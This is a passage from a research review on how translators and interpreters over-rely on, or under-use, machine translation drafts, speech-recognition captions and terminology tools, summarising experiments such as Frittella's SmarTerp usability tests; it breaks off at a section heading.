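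In *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality...*, Li and Daems (2025) had 16 students in China each revise two short English translations from Chinese, one by DeepL and one by a student, with eight errors in each. The students were not told who had translated the texts, but were asked to guess. Li and Daems scored the revisions by subtracting the errors introduced from the errors corrected, weighted by severity, and dividing by the errors in the text, so a perfect revision would score 1.

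With the news text, students did better when they believed a person had translated it, but the groups were small. The one student who took the machine version for human work scored 0.29, compared with 0.20 for the seven who recognised it. For the human version, the four who recognised it scored 0.20, and the four who thought it was a machine's scored 0.04. With the literary text, scores for the machine version were almost the same whichever the students believed (0.30 and 0.29), and everyone recognised the human version. Because the students formed these beliefs themselves, those who guessed wrongly may also have differed in skill.

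Li and Daems describe a 2020 experiment with professional translators that gives better evidence that the label matters. Joke Daems and Lieve Macken misled the translators about whether a person or a machine had produced a text. The translators changed and improved the text most when they revised a machine translation they believed was a person's work. The false label also went with better revision when they took a human translation for machine output. That is hard to explain if people simply trust machines more than they trust other translators.

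So a machine label may affect how carefully some translators work, but it does not explain why students miss so many errors. Even in the "haloalkane" sentence, 10 of the 24 students who thought they were checking a person's work failed to fix both problems.

### Post-editing compared with translating from scratch

Translators who miss many of the errors in a machine draft would not necessarily do better without it. *Post-editing vs. translating in the legal context* (Killman and Rodríguez-Castro, 2022) tested 26 English–Spanish translators on two legal passages of about 250 words each, a workplace drug and alcohol policy and an order for release from custody. Each person translated one passage from scratch and post-edited the other. A grader certified by the American Translators Association marked most of the results without knowing which had been post-edited.

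The post-edited texts averaged 14.5 errors, 37% fewer than the 22.9 in the others. Post-editing also took about 57 minutes instead of 67, though that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Beforehand, only 23% of participants had agreed that machine translation could improve quality.

The drafts came from Google Translate shortly before Google replaced its statistical system, which pieced sentences together from phrases in existing translations, with a neural one. They still supplied many legal terms that a translator might otherwise get wrong or spend time looking up, such as *desacato* for "contempt" and *comparecer* for "appear" in court. Participants named terminology most often as the area where the draft helped. But most of them translated only part-time and made many errors without a draft, so specialists in legal translation would probably gain less.

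Some post-editors still accepted wrong terms from the draft. In the drug policy, "users" became *usuarios*, which suggests people who use a computer or a service, instead of *consumidores*. The warning that an employee "shall be terminated" became *se dará por terminado*, which suits a contract better than a person.

Two participants, with 13 and 15 years of experience, finished the drug policy in under half an hour and would have passed the association's examination. At least half of the points they lost were for errors they left in from the draft. One of them also made 23 unnecessary changes, and a few of these introduced new errors. As with the students in Skitka's flight simulator, the aid improved the overall result but also caused some errors.

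*A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) reports a similar result for trainees. Those who post-edited and those who translated from scratch differed significantly in accuracy errors, fluency errors and total errors, and the post-edited texts were better overall. A machine draft seems to help most when translators are inexperienced or the terminology is difficult. In literary translation, where terminology is rarely the problem, a draft can make the result worse.

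### Wording inherited from the draft

A translator who has just read one version of a sentence may find it harder to think of another. Psychologists call this priming, in which exposure to a word or structure makes it come to mind more easily afterwards. The effect may be invisible in any single sentence, because each phrase carried over is acceptable, but noticeable over a whole book.

Researchers call the resulting style "post-editese." *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) describes it as a register distinct from both machine output and human translation. The paper cites Castilho and Resende, who found that post-edited literary texts were closer in style to the machine's output than to human translations. However, Scourneau and De Faria Pires note that results on post-editese conflict, sometimes within the same study.

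In *Creativity in translation* (2022), Guerberof-Arenas and Toral examined the effect with four professional literary translators, two working into Catalan and two into Dutch. Each translated half of Kurt Vonnegut's science fiction story "2BR02B" from scratch and post-edited a machine draft of the other half, while a colleague did the reverse. The drafts came from neural systems that were trained on novels and their translations.

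Beforehand, two annotators marked 185 places in the story that called for some invention, such as metaphors, puns and slang. Five literary translators then reviewed the results without knowing how anyone had produced them. They recorded where the translation departed from a literal rendering in a way that worked, which the researchers call a creative shift. They also gave points for errors according to severity and praised especially good solutions. The creativity score combines these:

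Creativity score = (creative shifts ÷ 185 − (error points − praise) ÷ words in the story) × 100

For the Catalan translation from scratch, 82 creative shifts in 185 places make 44%. The 31 error points minus 5 for praise, divided by 2,548 words, take off one percentage point, which leaves 43. The full results were:

| | From scratch | Post-edited | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan: creative shifts | 82 | 65 | 15 |
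| Catalan: error points | 31 | 66 | 416 |
| Catalan: creativity score | 43 | 33 | −8 |
| Dutch: creative shifts | 79 | 63 | 26 |
| Dutch: error points | 75 | 221 | 528 |
| Dutch: creativity score | 41 | 25 | −7 |

The post-edited versions were less inventive than the translations from scratch and had two to three times as many error points. The same translators had produced both, which surprised some reviewers. In interviews, the translators said the machine draft had "primed or conditioned" them and was hard to get away from even after they changed a sentence. One translator expected readers to notice no difference.

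Four translators and one story are too small a sample to establish how large the effect is, and two of the four had never post-edited before. All of them preferred translating from scratch, which may have influenced what they said in the interviews. The Dutch translators rated the machine's output lowest but changed less of it than the Catalan translators did, and the translator who was most dissatisfied with it kept the most.

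Commercial translations also show traces of the machine draft. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) analysed 24,220 segments from Amazon that an older system had translated from English into Hindi and post-editors had then corrected. They compared each finished segment with the old draft and a new translation by a more recent language model. The finished text was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of cases, closer to the new translation in 23.7%, and equally close to both in the rest.

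Nobody translated these segments from scratch, so it is unknown how much of the old wording the post-editors would have chosen anyway. They edited actively, making about 43 edits per 100 words on average, though the researchers had deliberately selected segments with changes of style. Wording from the old system can also pass into a newer one. When Dhaipule and colleagues trained the newer model to imitate the post-edits, its output became much more similar to them, but the share of segments that passed every quality check rose by only 1.8 percentage points.

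Vocabulary may carry over more readily than sentence structure. In Scourneau and De Faria Pires's experiment, the idiomatic GPT-5 draft had a richer vocabulary than the plain one, and almost the whole difference survived students' post-editing. The number of different words divided by the total was 0.534 for the idiomatic draft and 0.506 for the plain one before editing, and 0.530 and 0.503 afterward. The drafts also differed in how closely their syntax followed the English, but that difference was no longer significant after post-editing. This could mean that students rewrite clumsy sentences but keep the vocabulary, but with six texts on each side, the experiment could easily have missed a remaining difference in syntax. Inheriting wording is not always bad, since in this case students inherited more varied French.

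### Automation bias, anchoring or economy of effort

Keeping an acceptable phrase from the machine draft may make the text duller, but it is not automation bias, because it produces no error. The same mental process could still lead translators both to keep such phrases and to miss errors.

One possible explanation is anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, even if the number is arbitrary. Similarly, the first translation someone reads could limit which alternatives they consider, whether a person or a machine produced it.

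*Translation and Anchoring Bias* (Litwin, 2025) looked for anchoring in 94 Polish students' translations of an English text for tourists in Rhodes. The English text had been translated from Greek and contained the odd phrase "one can determine the ruins" of a church. The students were allowed to adapt the text for tourists and apparently used no machine translation. Even so, 66 of the 94 kept the ruins as something a visitor sees, instead of writing, for example, that the ruins stand opposite the palace. The same number kept the English word order, and 45 did both.

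Litwin counts this as anchoring, but keeping the structure of the source is often a sound way to translate. The translations were also classroom work, so students may have shared ideas, and no comparison group received the same information in another form. Still, the translations show that wording and structure carry over from whatever text is in front of the translator. Some of the similarity between a machine's draft and its post-edited version may come from the source text they share.

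A simpler explanation is that post-editors keep adequate wording because it saves work and because clients usually ask them to. Scansani and colleagues told their students to use as much of the existing translation as they could. Under such instructions, a text resembles the draft partly because the translator did as asked. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral similarly suggest that the Dutch translators, who were new to post-editing, may have felt they had to preserve the draft.

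Saving effort does not fully explain the results of their experiment. When post-editing, the translators used less than half as many keystrokes (91 per paragraph instead of 194), but they took about as long (220 seconds instead of 216) and found the work harder. They seem to have spent the time saved on typing trying to improve sentences that they would have written differently from the start. That fits priming or anchoring better than laziness. It does not fit a belief in the machine's superior judgement, since none of the four translators preferred working with the drafts.

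An experiment could separate these explanations by letting translators read a draft, then taking it away and asking them to translate on a blank page. Keeping the machine's wording would no longer save typing, so if their translations resembled the draft much more closely than those of people who had never seen it, that would point to priming or anchoring. To isolate trust in machines, the researchers could tell half of the translators that a person had written the draft. None of the experiments described here combined these steps.

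The reason translators keep a machine draft's wording matters for the design of translation software. If they do it to save effort, a different brief or better pay might change their behaviour. If reading the draft narrows what they can think of, they would need to write their own version before seeing it, at least for difficult passages.

Whether a term is an error can depend on the client. "Haloalkane" is a correct name for the compounds in question, and a post-editor could reasonably leave it in a text for general readers. It was an error in the Bologna experiment because the termbase required "alkyl halides". The student could not have discovered this by comparing the sentence with the Italian, however carefully.

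## Interpreting experiments: what happens when the screen and the speaker disagree

Interpreters get far more numbers right when a screen displays them. But when the text contradicts the speaker, even professionals often fail to say what the speaker said. The evidence for the benefit comes mostly from students using accurate or nearly accurate displays. The best evidence for the risk comes from an experiment that used a written script rather than machine output.

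### How much a display of numbers helps

Numbers are hard to interpret because interpreters can rarely guess them from context and cannot paraphrase them. Desmet, Vandierendonck and Defrancq (2018), in *Simultaneous interpretation of numbers and the impact of technological support*, tested whether a display would help. Ten postgraduate students in Ghent, seven working from French and three from German, each interpreted four speeches into Dutch, with 20 numbers in each speech. During the last two speeches, a large screen showed each number as soon as the speaker had finished saying it, with the two previous numbers above it. The researchers advanced prepared PowerPoint slides by hand instead of using speech recognition, so the display was always right and almost immediate.

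Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 86.5%, and errors fell from 174 to 54 out of 400 numbers. The students gained most on the numbers they found hardest without help:

| Type of number | Correct without display | Correct with display |
|---|---|---|
| Complex whole numbers (such as 387) | 32% | 82% |
| Decimals | 51% | 90% |
| Simple whole numbers (such as 87) | 70% | 85% |
| Years | 73% | 89% |

All the students first interpreted the two speeches without the display, so practice may explain part of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain 30 percentage points.

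The students still got 54 numbers wrong with the right answer on the screen, an under-reliance rate of 13.5%. They left out 39 of these altogether. Desmet and colleagues suggest that the students may have dropped a number to keep up in a dense passage, or that they may have listened less closely because they expected the number on the screen, and then lacked the context to use it. Two students said that the display sometimes drew their attention to the numbers at the expense of everything else. The experiment cannot provide an over-reliance rate because the display never showed a wrong number.

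In 2021, Bart Defrancq and Claudio Fantinuoli tested real speech recognition with InterpretBank, a CAI tool that showed a running transcript with the numbers highlighted. Its precision was 96%. *Enhancing numerical accuracy in simultaneous interpreting students* (Russello and Carbutto, 2023) reports that the share of numbers participants got wrong fell from 32.3% to 9.8%. The participants had never used the tool before and consulted it for just over half of the numbers.

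Relying on a display this accurate is reasonable because it is right much more often than an interpreter working alone. Defrancq and Fantinuoli saw some signs of over-reliance, but their experiment gave participants few chances to show it. An interpreter who looked at half of the displayed numbers would see only about two wrong ones for every 100 displayed.

Displays seem to help with terms as well, though the evidence is thinner. In *The Use of ASR-CAI Tools and their Impact on Interpreters' Performance* (Tammasrisawat and Rangponsumrit, 2023), four trainees in Bangkok interpreted two fast medical talks into Thai, each with about 60 specialised terms. They used InterpretBank for the first talk and a glossary document they could consult for the second. The trainees made fewer errors, left out less and rendered terms better with InterpretBank, even though practice should have favoured the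 glossary. But the researchers had loaded the tool with a glossary prepared for these talks, which is about the best case for any terminology display.

### When the script contradicts the speaker

Conference speakers often read from a script, and interpreters like to have a copy in the booth. But the speaker may skip a paragraph, update a figure or add a name. The professional rule is to follow the speaker, so an interpreter with a script has to keep comparing what they hear with what they read.

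*Multimodal processing in simultaneous interpreting with text* (Chmiel, Janikowski and Lijewska, 2020) tested how well interpreters handle mismatches between a speech and its written text. Twenty-four professional conference interpreters heard a speech and saw its text, which differed from the spoken version at points the researchers had chosen. The differences were in numbers, names and, for comparison, ordinary words. The researchers measured accuracy and tracked the interpreters' eye movements.

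The interpreters were about 90% accurate on items where speech and text matched and about 25% accurate where they conflicted, according to the summary in Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), *From sight to insight*. Chmiel and colleagues found that the text reduced accuracy on the conflicting items, but found no evidence that it improved accuracy on the matching ones. Interpreters did best with numbers, whether or not the text matched the speech.

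With accuracy at 25%, the over-reliance rate, meaning how often interpreters followed the text, could be 75% at most. It may be lower, because an interpreter who notices a conflict may leave the item out, choose a vaguer word or make some other error. A rate somewhat below 75% would still be similar to the 65% in Skitka's flight simulator. Students in the simulator could look at the gauges again, but the interpreters could not hear the word again.

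However, the script in this experiment was not machine-made, so the result is not automation bias in the strict sense. Interpreters have good reason to think that someone checked the figures in a script, because it comes from the speaker or the speaker's office. They might be more suspicious of live captions, which come from software that most interpreters have seen make mistakes. But they might also trust captions more, because a caption is supposed to record what the speaker has just said, while a script only records what the speaker planned to say. An experiment with scripts cannot show which is the case.

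Some evidence suggests that interpreters notice a mismatch. Ma and Wang (2025), in *Examining cognitive processing in simultaneous interpreting with text*, tracked the eyes of 20 postgraduate trainees who interpreted from English into Chinese with a script. When the speaker departed from the script, the trainees spent a larger share of their time looking at the video of the speaker and a smaller share looking at the script. The shift was larger among those who had been given more time to read the script beforehand, perhaps because they knew it well enough to recognise a departure quickly.

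Looking up at the speaker suggests that a trainee was not simply reading the script aloud, although what they then said may still have been wrong. The effect of preparation is also encouraging, because studying a text for longer could have made people rely on it more. Preparation could similarly help with terminology, since an interpreter who has studied the client's terms is better able to notice a wrong one on the screen.

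### Why interpreters follow the text

Chmiel and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is visual dominance, also called the Colavita effect after the psychologist Francis Colavita. In his experiments in the 1970s, people pressed one key when they saw a light and another when they heard a tone. When both came at once, they mostly pressed only the light key. If something similar happens in the booth, the written number displaces the spoken one before the interpreter makes any decision.

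The other explanation is that interpreters follow the text deliberately, to avoid risk. When an interpreter hears a number that differs from the one in the text, the speaker may have changed it, but the interpreter may also have misheard it. According to Guo and colleagues, the experiment also involved a challenging accent, which makes mishearing more likely.

An invented example shows how sensible this can be. Suppose that a speaker reads out 1,000 numbers and departs from the script on 20 of them, and that the interpreter mishears one number in ten because of the accent:

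| | Numbers | Misheard | Heard correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker follows the script | 980 | 98 (script is right) | 882 (no conflict) |
| Speaker departs from the script | 20 | 2 (probably neither is right) | 18 (ear is right) |

The interpreter notices a conflict 118 times, and the script is right in 98 of these cases (83%), so following the script is the better policy. If the speaker is easy to understand and the interpreter mishears only one number in 100, there are about 30 conflicts, and the script is right in only about ten of them. The interpreter then does better to trust their own ears. The habit of following the script, which works well with difficult speakers, would cause errors with clear ones, and also in any experiment where researchers plant more mismatches than interpreters meet at work.

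The two explanations call for different remedies. Interpreters who deliberately follow the text could reconsider if they knew how often it was wrong, for example from a tool's measured error rate. Knowing the error rate would do little for interpreters who never notice the conflict. The accuracy figures fit both explanations. To distinguish between them, researchers could stop the recording after a mismatch and ask the interpreter what the speaker had said.

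Memory may also play a part. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Seeber and others in which professionals with a script tended to look at the sentence before the one they were hearing. They seemed to use the text to help them speak rather than to understand. An interpreter working this way reads a number off the page two or three seconds after hearing it, when the memory of the spoken number is fading but the written one is still visible.

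The same would apply to captions and term displays, which stay on screen after the speaker has moved on. It would also help explain why displays are so useful when they are correct.

### Reading captions while listening

Guo and colleagues used eye tracking to study how 27 students in Macao used live captions while interpreting a four-minute Chinese speech into English. The students had little experience of simultaneous interpreting, and 23 of them had usable eye-tracking data. Captions from iFlyrec, a commercial speech recognition tool, appeared beside the video of the speaker. About 3% of the words were wrong, and the text appeared 1.1 seconds late on average.

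These students spent an average of 85% of their viewing time on the captions. When asked afterwards, the full group estimated that 54% of their attention, on average, had gone to the captions. The two figures measure different things, because a person can look at a caption while concentrating on the voice. In about three quarters of cases, the students looked at a sentence before they began to interpret it, so they were mostly using the captions as a source, not to check what they had already said.

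The students also began each sentence an average of 12.2 seconds after the speaker did. Guo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments without captions, in which the lag was 5 to 7 seconds and about 3 seconds. The captions filled three screens of ten sentences each, and the lag grew by roughly 1.5 to 1.7 seconds with each sentence on a screen. Students said in interviews that having the whole text made them feel they had to include everything. Some found it hard to keep listening.

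The set-up probably encouraged this. The captions stayed in place until the student had finished the screen and pressed a key to start the next part, so falling behind had no consequences. In a real meeting, the text would scroll away and the speaker would carry on. Guo and colleagues also do not compare the same students' lag with and without captions. The growing delay may therefore reflect the students' inexperience and the stationary text as much as the captions themselves.

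If interpreters do fall this far behind at work, though, they would find it much harder to catch caption errors. Someone who starts interpreting a sentence 12 seconds late can no longer compare the words on the screen with a fresh memory of what the speaker said.

Reliance on the captions varied widely between students. One looked at them only 2.5% of the time, having decided to avoid them after finding them distracting in a practice session at home. Nineteen of the 27 said they divided their attention automatically, and eight said they did so deliberately. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which five professional interpreters looked at YouTube's automatic captions much more than at the speaker's face, and most of all at the numbers.

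An interpreter could watch the captions constantly and still reject every error, so looking at them for a long time does not necessarily mean over-relying on them. The captions contained so few errors that we cannot use the eye-tracking data to estimate how many students would have noticed one. Some students worried that the captions might mislead them, especially with accented speakers.

### Transcripts in consecutive and dialogue interpreting

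Consecutive interpreters have more time to compare a transcript with what they heard, but they also have their own notes to read. *Does automatic speech recognition help in consecutive interpreting that involves varying accents?* (Yu and Shao, 2025) reports an experiment with 24 student interpreters in China, who had five two-hour training sessions with transcripts beforehand. Each student interpreted four short English speeches into Chinese, two with an automatic transcript and two without. An American gave two of the speeches, and a Brazilian with a strong Portuguese accent gave the other two. The transcript scrolled during the speech and stayed on the screen while the student interpreted. Three experienced interpreter trainers rated the results without knowing which students had used a transcript.

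The recordings of 23 students showed a trade-off:

| | Effect of the transcript |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and completeness | Better (p = 0.014) |
| Speed of delivery | Slower (p = 0.004) |
| Silent pauses | More frequent (p < 0.001) |
| Quality of the Chinese | Worse with the accented speaker (p = 0.035), no significant effect with the American |
| Overall quality | No significant effect |

The transcript did not significantly change how hard the students found the work, either.

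Yu and Shao think that the students may have relied too heavily on the transcript when the speaker was difficult to understand. Some students stopped taking notes and translated from the screen. With the English words in front of them, they may have kept to English sentence structure, which produces poor Chinese. Post-editors similarly keep the wording of a machine draft, but here the influence comes from the source language, which the machine has only transcribed.

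This account is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Poor Chinese is a different problem from a wrong number or term, and nobody counted how often students repeated the transcript's mistakes. There were few mistakes to repeat, since even the worst of the four transcripts contained only 19, and 12 of those involved small words such as articles and prepositions. The accent also had no significant effect on the students' overall performance, so it may not have been difficult enough to show what happens when an interpreter relies heavily on the screen.

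In a healthcare experiment, transcripts with many more errors still seemed to help. Tan, Orăsan and Braun (2025), in *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting*, had four trainees interpret scripted consultations between a kidney specialist and a patient. Between 15% and 20% of the words in the transcript of the doctor's English were wrong. The trainees worked under four conditions: no support, a display of terms and numbers, a full transcript, and a bullet-point summary that ChatGPT had written from the transcript. All three kinds of support included translations of terms and numbers. The researchers analysed only the interpreting from English into Chinese.

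The trainees interpreted better with either the full transcript or the summary than without support, and they preferred the full transcript. One reason may be that the video paused after each turn while the text appeared, so they could read it without missing anything. They had also just heard the sentence, which would make many recognition errors easy to spot.

The summary is riskier in principle. A garbled word in a transcript often looks wrong, but a language model may turn it into a fluent bullet point or omit it, leaving the interpreter less evidence of an error. Tan and colleagues had only four trainees, so they could not establish whether this happened often enough to matter, and they present the experiment mainly as a trial of their method.

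### The tool compared with a human boothmate

Simultaneous interpreters' colleagues already write down numbers for them on a notepad, so comparing a tool with a human boothmate is fairer than comparing it with no help. Russello and Carbutto had 16 students in Rome interpret a nine-minute speech on employment from English into Italian. The speech contained 64 numbers, including awkward ones such as "11.274 million". Eight students had a fellow student beside them who wrote down the numbers. The other eight saw a recording of InterpretBank's display, so all eight received the same suggestions.

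| | Human boothmate | InterpretBank |
|---|---|---|
| Reported error rate | 55.6% | 50% |
| Errors counted | 249 | 257 |
| Numbers left out | 192 | 180 |
| Wrong order of magnitude | 10 | 16 |
| Intelligibility, out of 6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Disturbance from pauses, out of 5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The tool's apparent advantage may not be real. For eight students with 64 numbers each, the total is 512, so 249 errors would be 48.6% and 257 would be 50.2%. The reported 55.6% would fit 249 errors in a group of seven. Depending on which figure is right, the tool did slightly better than the boothmates or about equally well. With groups this small, neither result would show that one kind of help is better.

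The tool displayed 51 of the 64 numbers correctly, got five wrong and failed to show eight. Across eight students, that makes 408 correct displays, but the students rendered only about 255 numbers correctly. At least 153 correct displays, or 37%, therefore did not lead to a correct rendering. This is under-reliance by the formula, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the students distrusted the tool. Half of the numbers appeared more than 2.7 seconds late, and one took almost 19 seconds, so the students may have already moved on to the next sentence.

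Some of the mistakes look like commission errors. When the screen showed "11.2 174 million" instead of 11.274 million, one student said "174 million". Other students turned the same garbled display into "11 million", a sensible approximation. When students got the order of magnitude wrong, the display was almost always wrong or incomplete.

Russello and Carbutto report that students left out many numbers because the tool omitted them or displayed them late, and see this as a sign of over-reliance. They may be right, but the students with a human boothmate left out slightly more numbers in total, and the study had no group that worked without help.

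The experiment also barred the human boothmates, who were students themselves, from suggesting terms or taking over. The researchers did not collect the boothmates' notes, so there is no record of how often the students wrote down a wrong number or none at all. An experienced colleague, unlike the tool, can ignore the easy numbers, add what a figure refers to or signal that they missed it too. The interpreter is then less likely to take silence to mean that there was nothing to write down.

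### What students and near-perfect captions cannot show

Most of these experiments used students, who have more to gain from a display than professionals. In earlier studies reviewed by Desmet and colleagues in their chapter of *Interpreting and technology* (2018), students got 44% of numbers wrong when the speaker was slow and 56% when the speaker was fast, compared with nearly 30% and 43% for professionals. In recordings from the European Parliament, the error rate was about 18%, possibly because a colleague was writing numbers down. A tool that cuts students' errors by two thirds in a laboratory may help much less in a booth where two experienced interpreters already work together.

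It is less clear whether professionals are also better at resisting wrong suggestions. They know more about the subject and may notice an implausible figure, and interpreting takes them less effort, which leaves more attention for checking. But Chmiel's experiment tested professionals, and they did badly when the text and the speaker disagreed. Experience with scripts may even have taught them to trust what they read. Still, Tan and colleagues cite an experiment by Rodríguez González and others in which professionals made fewer errors overall with automatic transcripts, though more errors of style.

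Nearly perfect captions contain too few errors to calculate a meaningful over-reliance rate. If 3% of words are wrong and numbers are as likely to be wrong as other words, a speech with 20 numbers contains 0.6 wrong numbers on average.

Tianyun Li and Agnieszka Chmiel had 23 professionals interpret without captions and with captions that were 100%, 95%, 90% and 80% accurate. Captions improved the interpreters' accuracy, and the researchers suggest that captions should be at least 90% accurate. The interpreters looked at the captions more than at the speaker, even when one word in five was wrong.

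An overall accuracy score doesn't show what interpreters did when the displayed words were wrong. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in a live display and record whether the interpreter followed the speaker, repeated the error, said something else or left the item out. They would also need an unaided group for comparison. Desmet and colleagues called in 2018 for research into what interpreters do when speech recognition contradicts the speaker. The script experiment suggests that many would follow the screen, but it is still unknown how many would follow a machine's caption.

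## Usability tests: what interpreters do when a terminology tool is wrong or silent

*Usability research for interpreter-centred technology* (Frittella, 2023) reports tests of SmarTerp, a CAI tool that displays names, numbers, acronyms and specialised terms. When the tool failed to show one of these, professional interpreters usually left it out. They also dropped words that they knew well and that the tool was never meant to show, such as "minister".

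In a usability test, typical users do realistic tasks with a product while a researcher looks for where the design causes them trouble. Frittella ran these tests within the SmarTerp project to improve the tool. Nobody interpreted without the tool for comparison, so the results show what went wrong but often not why.

### How the tests worked

Five Italian conference interpreters took part in a pilot, and ten with at least ten years' experience took part in the main study. After a self-paced course of about an hour and a half, they each interpreted the same English speech into Italian. The speech was a welcome address to an African Union conference. Frittella chose a setting that most of them would not know, and wrote the speech so that difficult passages alternated with easy ones.

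The interpreters watched a video of the speaker and a recording of SmarTerp's display, so everyone in a group saw the same suggestions at the same moments. Frittella gives the latency as 0.2 seconds in one chapter and two seconds in another. Most of the interpreters complained that the latency was too long, which fits the two-second figure.

Earlier research on CAI tools mostly counted correct terms and numbers. Frittella also checked whether the whole statement made sense and matched the speech. A correct rendition scored 100%, a general summary without the item scored 30%, and an omission or serious error scored 0%. The success rates below are averages of these scores, so a rate of 45% does not mean 45% of the terms were right.

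### Wrong and missing suggestions

In the pilot, the tool should have displayed 45 items. It showed 37 correctly, got five wrong and missed three, which makes its precision 88% (37 ÷ 42) and its recall 82% (37 ÷ 45). The interpreters also stumbled over seven other elements, such as job titles, that the tool could not recognise by design. With five interpreters, each item produced five renditions:

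| What the screen showed | Renditions | Fully correct | Serious error | Left out | Minor problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right item | 185 | 129 (70%) | 15 (8%) | 16 (9%) | 25 (13%) |
| A wrong item | 25 | 11 (44%) | 12 (48%) | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) |
| Nothing, because of a fault | 15 | 1 (7%) | 0 | 14 (93%) | 0 |
| Nothing, by design | 35 | 11 (31%) | 7 (20%) | 14 (40%) | 3 (9%) |

When the interpreters failed, they mostly said something wrong if the screen showed something wrong, and said nothing if a fault had left it blank. But the 48% is based on only five tool errors and the 93% on only three tool omissions, so one unusually hard item could change either figure substantially.

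Serious errors were not always copies of the tool's error, so the 48% is also not quite an over-reliance rate. In one case Frittella describes, the speaker said that Madagascar had produced about 58,000 metric tons of nickel, and the screen showed "58.00.00". Italian uses dots to separate thousands, so this looks like 58 million with some zeros missing. One interpreter said 58 million tons, more than 20 times annual world production. Of the five interpreters, two gave an implausible figure, two connected the information wrongly and one summarised the passage. The garbled number seems to have disrupted their rendering of the sentence as well as supplying a wrong figure.

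The interpreters got 11 of the 25 renditions fully right despite a wrong suggestion. They must have taken these from the speaker, so they had not stopped listening altogether.

One of the three tool omissions occurred in a list of rare metals. The speaker named praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium, but the tool showed only the first and last. All five interpreters named those two and left out dysprosium.

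For the main study, the developers corrected the display, but it accidentally missed one number. The number came from a sentence forecasting a 150% rise in African production of liquefied natural gas, from 28 million tonnes a year in 2018 to 84 million by 2025. Six of the ten interpreters left out the missing number and one got it wrong. In an example Frittella quotes, the interpreter moved the 28 million tonnes from 2018 to "next year".

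### Correct items in incorrect sentences

Interpreters could still get a sentence wrong when the tool displayed its terms correctly. In the main study, they scored 99% on the list of three metals, which the tool now displayed in full. They scored only 45% on a sentence with three terms that depended on each other: a porous, high-rank coal matrix can store more hydrocarbons, which makes coal-bed methane reservoirs commercially attractive. All three terms were on the screen. Two interpreters conveyed the sentence correctly, two did so in part, four gave only the general idea, and two said something nonsensical or different in meaning. One of the last two listed a coal matrix, a storage capacity and coal-bed methane without connecting them.

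The tool's suggestions were right and the sentence would be hard without a tool, so the low score alone does not show automation bias. Giving the general idea may even be sensible, although it scored only 30%. The comparison also covers only one list and one sentence. But it shows that a test that counts only correct terms can overrate a tool, because an interpreter can read all the terms aloud without understanding how they fit together.

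The missing job titles come closer to automation bias. The speaker greeted Soraya Hakuziyaremye, Rwanda's Minister of Trade and Industry, and Giovanie Biha, Deputy Executive Secretary of the UN Economic Commission for Africa. The tool displayed the names and organisations but not the titles. One interpreter accordingly greeted Hakuziyaremye "from the Ministry of Trade and Industry" and Biha "from the Economic Commission for Africa". Every interpreter in the main study lost at least some information in this way, although any of them could have translated "minister" without help.

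The interpreters may have missed the titles because they were busy reading the names. Several leaned forward and squinted at the screen, and nine of the ten mispronounced "Hakuziyaremye". Four called Biha "Mr", although the speaker had said "Ms". One interpreter in the pilot thought that, without the tool, they would have managed either the names or the titles in the conference programme, but not both. If so, the tool changed which information the interpreters lost, from an unfamiliar name to an ordinary word.

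Interpreters also made mistakes with the information around numbers. The speaker said that Namibia's diamond production was 2.52 million carats, but the tool did not display "diamond production". Six of the ten interpreters got the product wrong or left it out, and one said Namibia had produced 2.52 million of nickel, the product in the previous sentence. "Nickel" was still highlighted on the screen. In another sentence, the speaker gave the market value of AngloGold Ashanti and described it as the largest mining company headquartered in Africa. Most interpreters rendered the company's name and value accurately, but only one gave the description completely and correctly.

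### A correct word that looked wrong

The interpreters also rejected a correct suggestion. When the speaker put Africa's gross domestic product at 3.42 trillion dollars, the tool displayed the figure with *bilione*, a correct but rarely used Italian word for "trillion". The Italian for an English "billion" is *miliardo*.

Six of the ten interpreters said *miliardi*, which made a continent's economy a thousand times too small. Two of the six first read out the tool's correct word, then changed it to *miliardi*. Another two said *trilioni*, a loanword from English that many Italians use, though strictly it means a million times the correct figure. Only two used the tool's word. By the formula, the under-reliance rate for this item was 80%, but only the six who said *miliardi* gave the audience a clearly wrong figure.

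Afterwards, one of the six said, "I don't understand how the tool got that wrong." They distrusted a correct suggestion but still relied on the screen more than on the speaker, who had clearly said "trillion". Frittella thinks they took *bilione* for the English "billion" and translated that. Correcting the supposed mistake probably left them too little attention to notice the result was absurd. An interpreter who had not looked at the screen might well have got the number right.

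### No time to check

The interpreters' accounts show that suggestions were hard to judge because there was so little time. One interpreter, under the pseudonym Molly, said that an interpreter sees the suggestion, starts to read it out and assesses it while speaking, but by then it is too late to offer an alternative. Another, Laila, wanted to use the unfamiliar terms because they were there, but had no time to examine them and wondered afterwards what would have happened if they had been wrong.

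More time would not always have helped. Diana, from the pilot, explained that interpreters usually remember the terms in their own glossaries. Diana therefore looked at the tool mainly for new terms, and didn't know enough to judge whether its suggestions were right: "I can only trust it."

Several interpreters noticed they had become less attentive. Sally, also from the pilot, stopped listening for numbers and waited for them to appear. In the main study, four of the ten said they normally write numbers down but had not because they expected the tool to supply them. Writing them down might have saved the number the tool missed. All but one of the pilot interpreters said they felt prompted to say whatever appeared, even when summarising would have been better. The exception, Carlo, looked away from the screen after losing track of a passage, because an isolated term is useless to someone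 who has not understood the sentence.

Some interpreters in the main study began a sentence without waiting for the display, then fitted the item in when it appeared. They did best on the most crowded passages. Those who waited for the tool often made mistakes in the second or third sentence, perhaps because they had too much to remember. Starting early resembles the advice to decide before seeing the machine's answer, but the difference between the groups is weak evidence for it, since the better interpreters may have had less need to wait.

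Interpreters do not always know when the tool has misled them. At least two in the pilot called it very useful in passages where they had made serious errors. They also tended to blame themselves when they left out an item that the tool had missed, but to blame the tool when it showed something wrong. Interpreters may therefore stay confident in a tool that omits many items, which is one reason Frittella recommends showing fewer but more reliable items.

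### Whether the tool caused the errors

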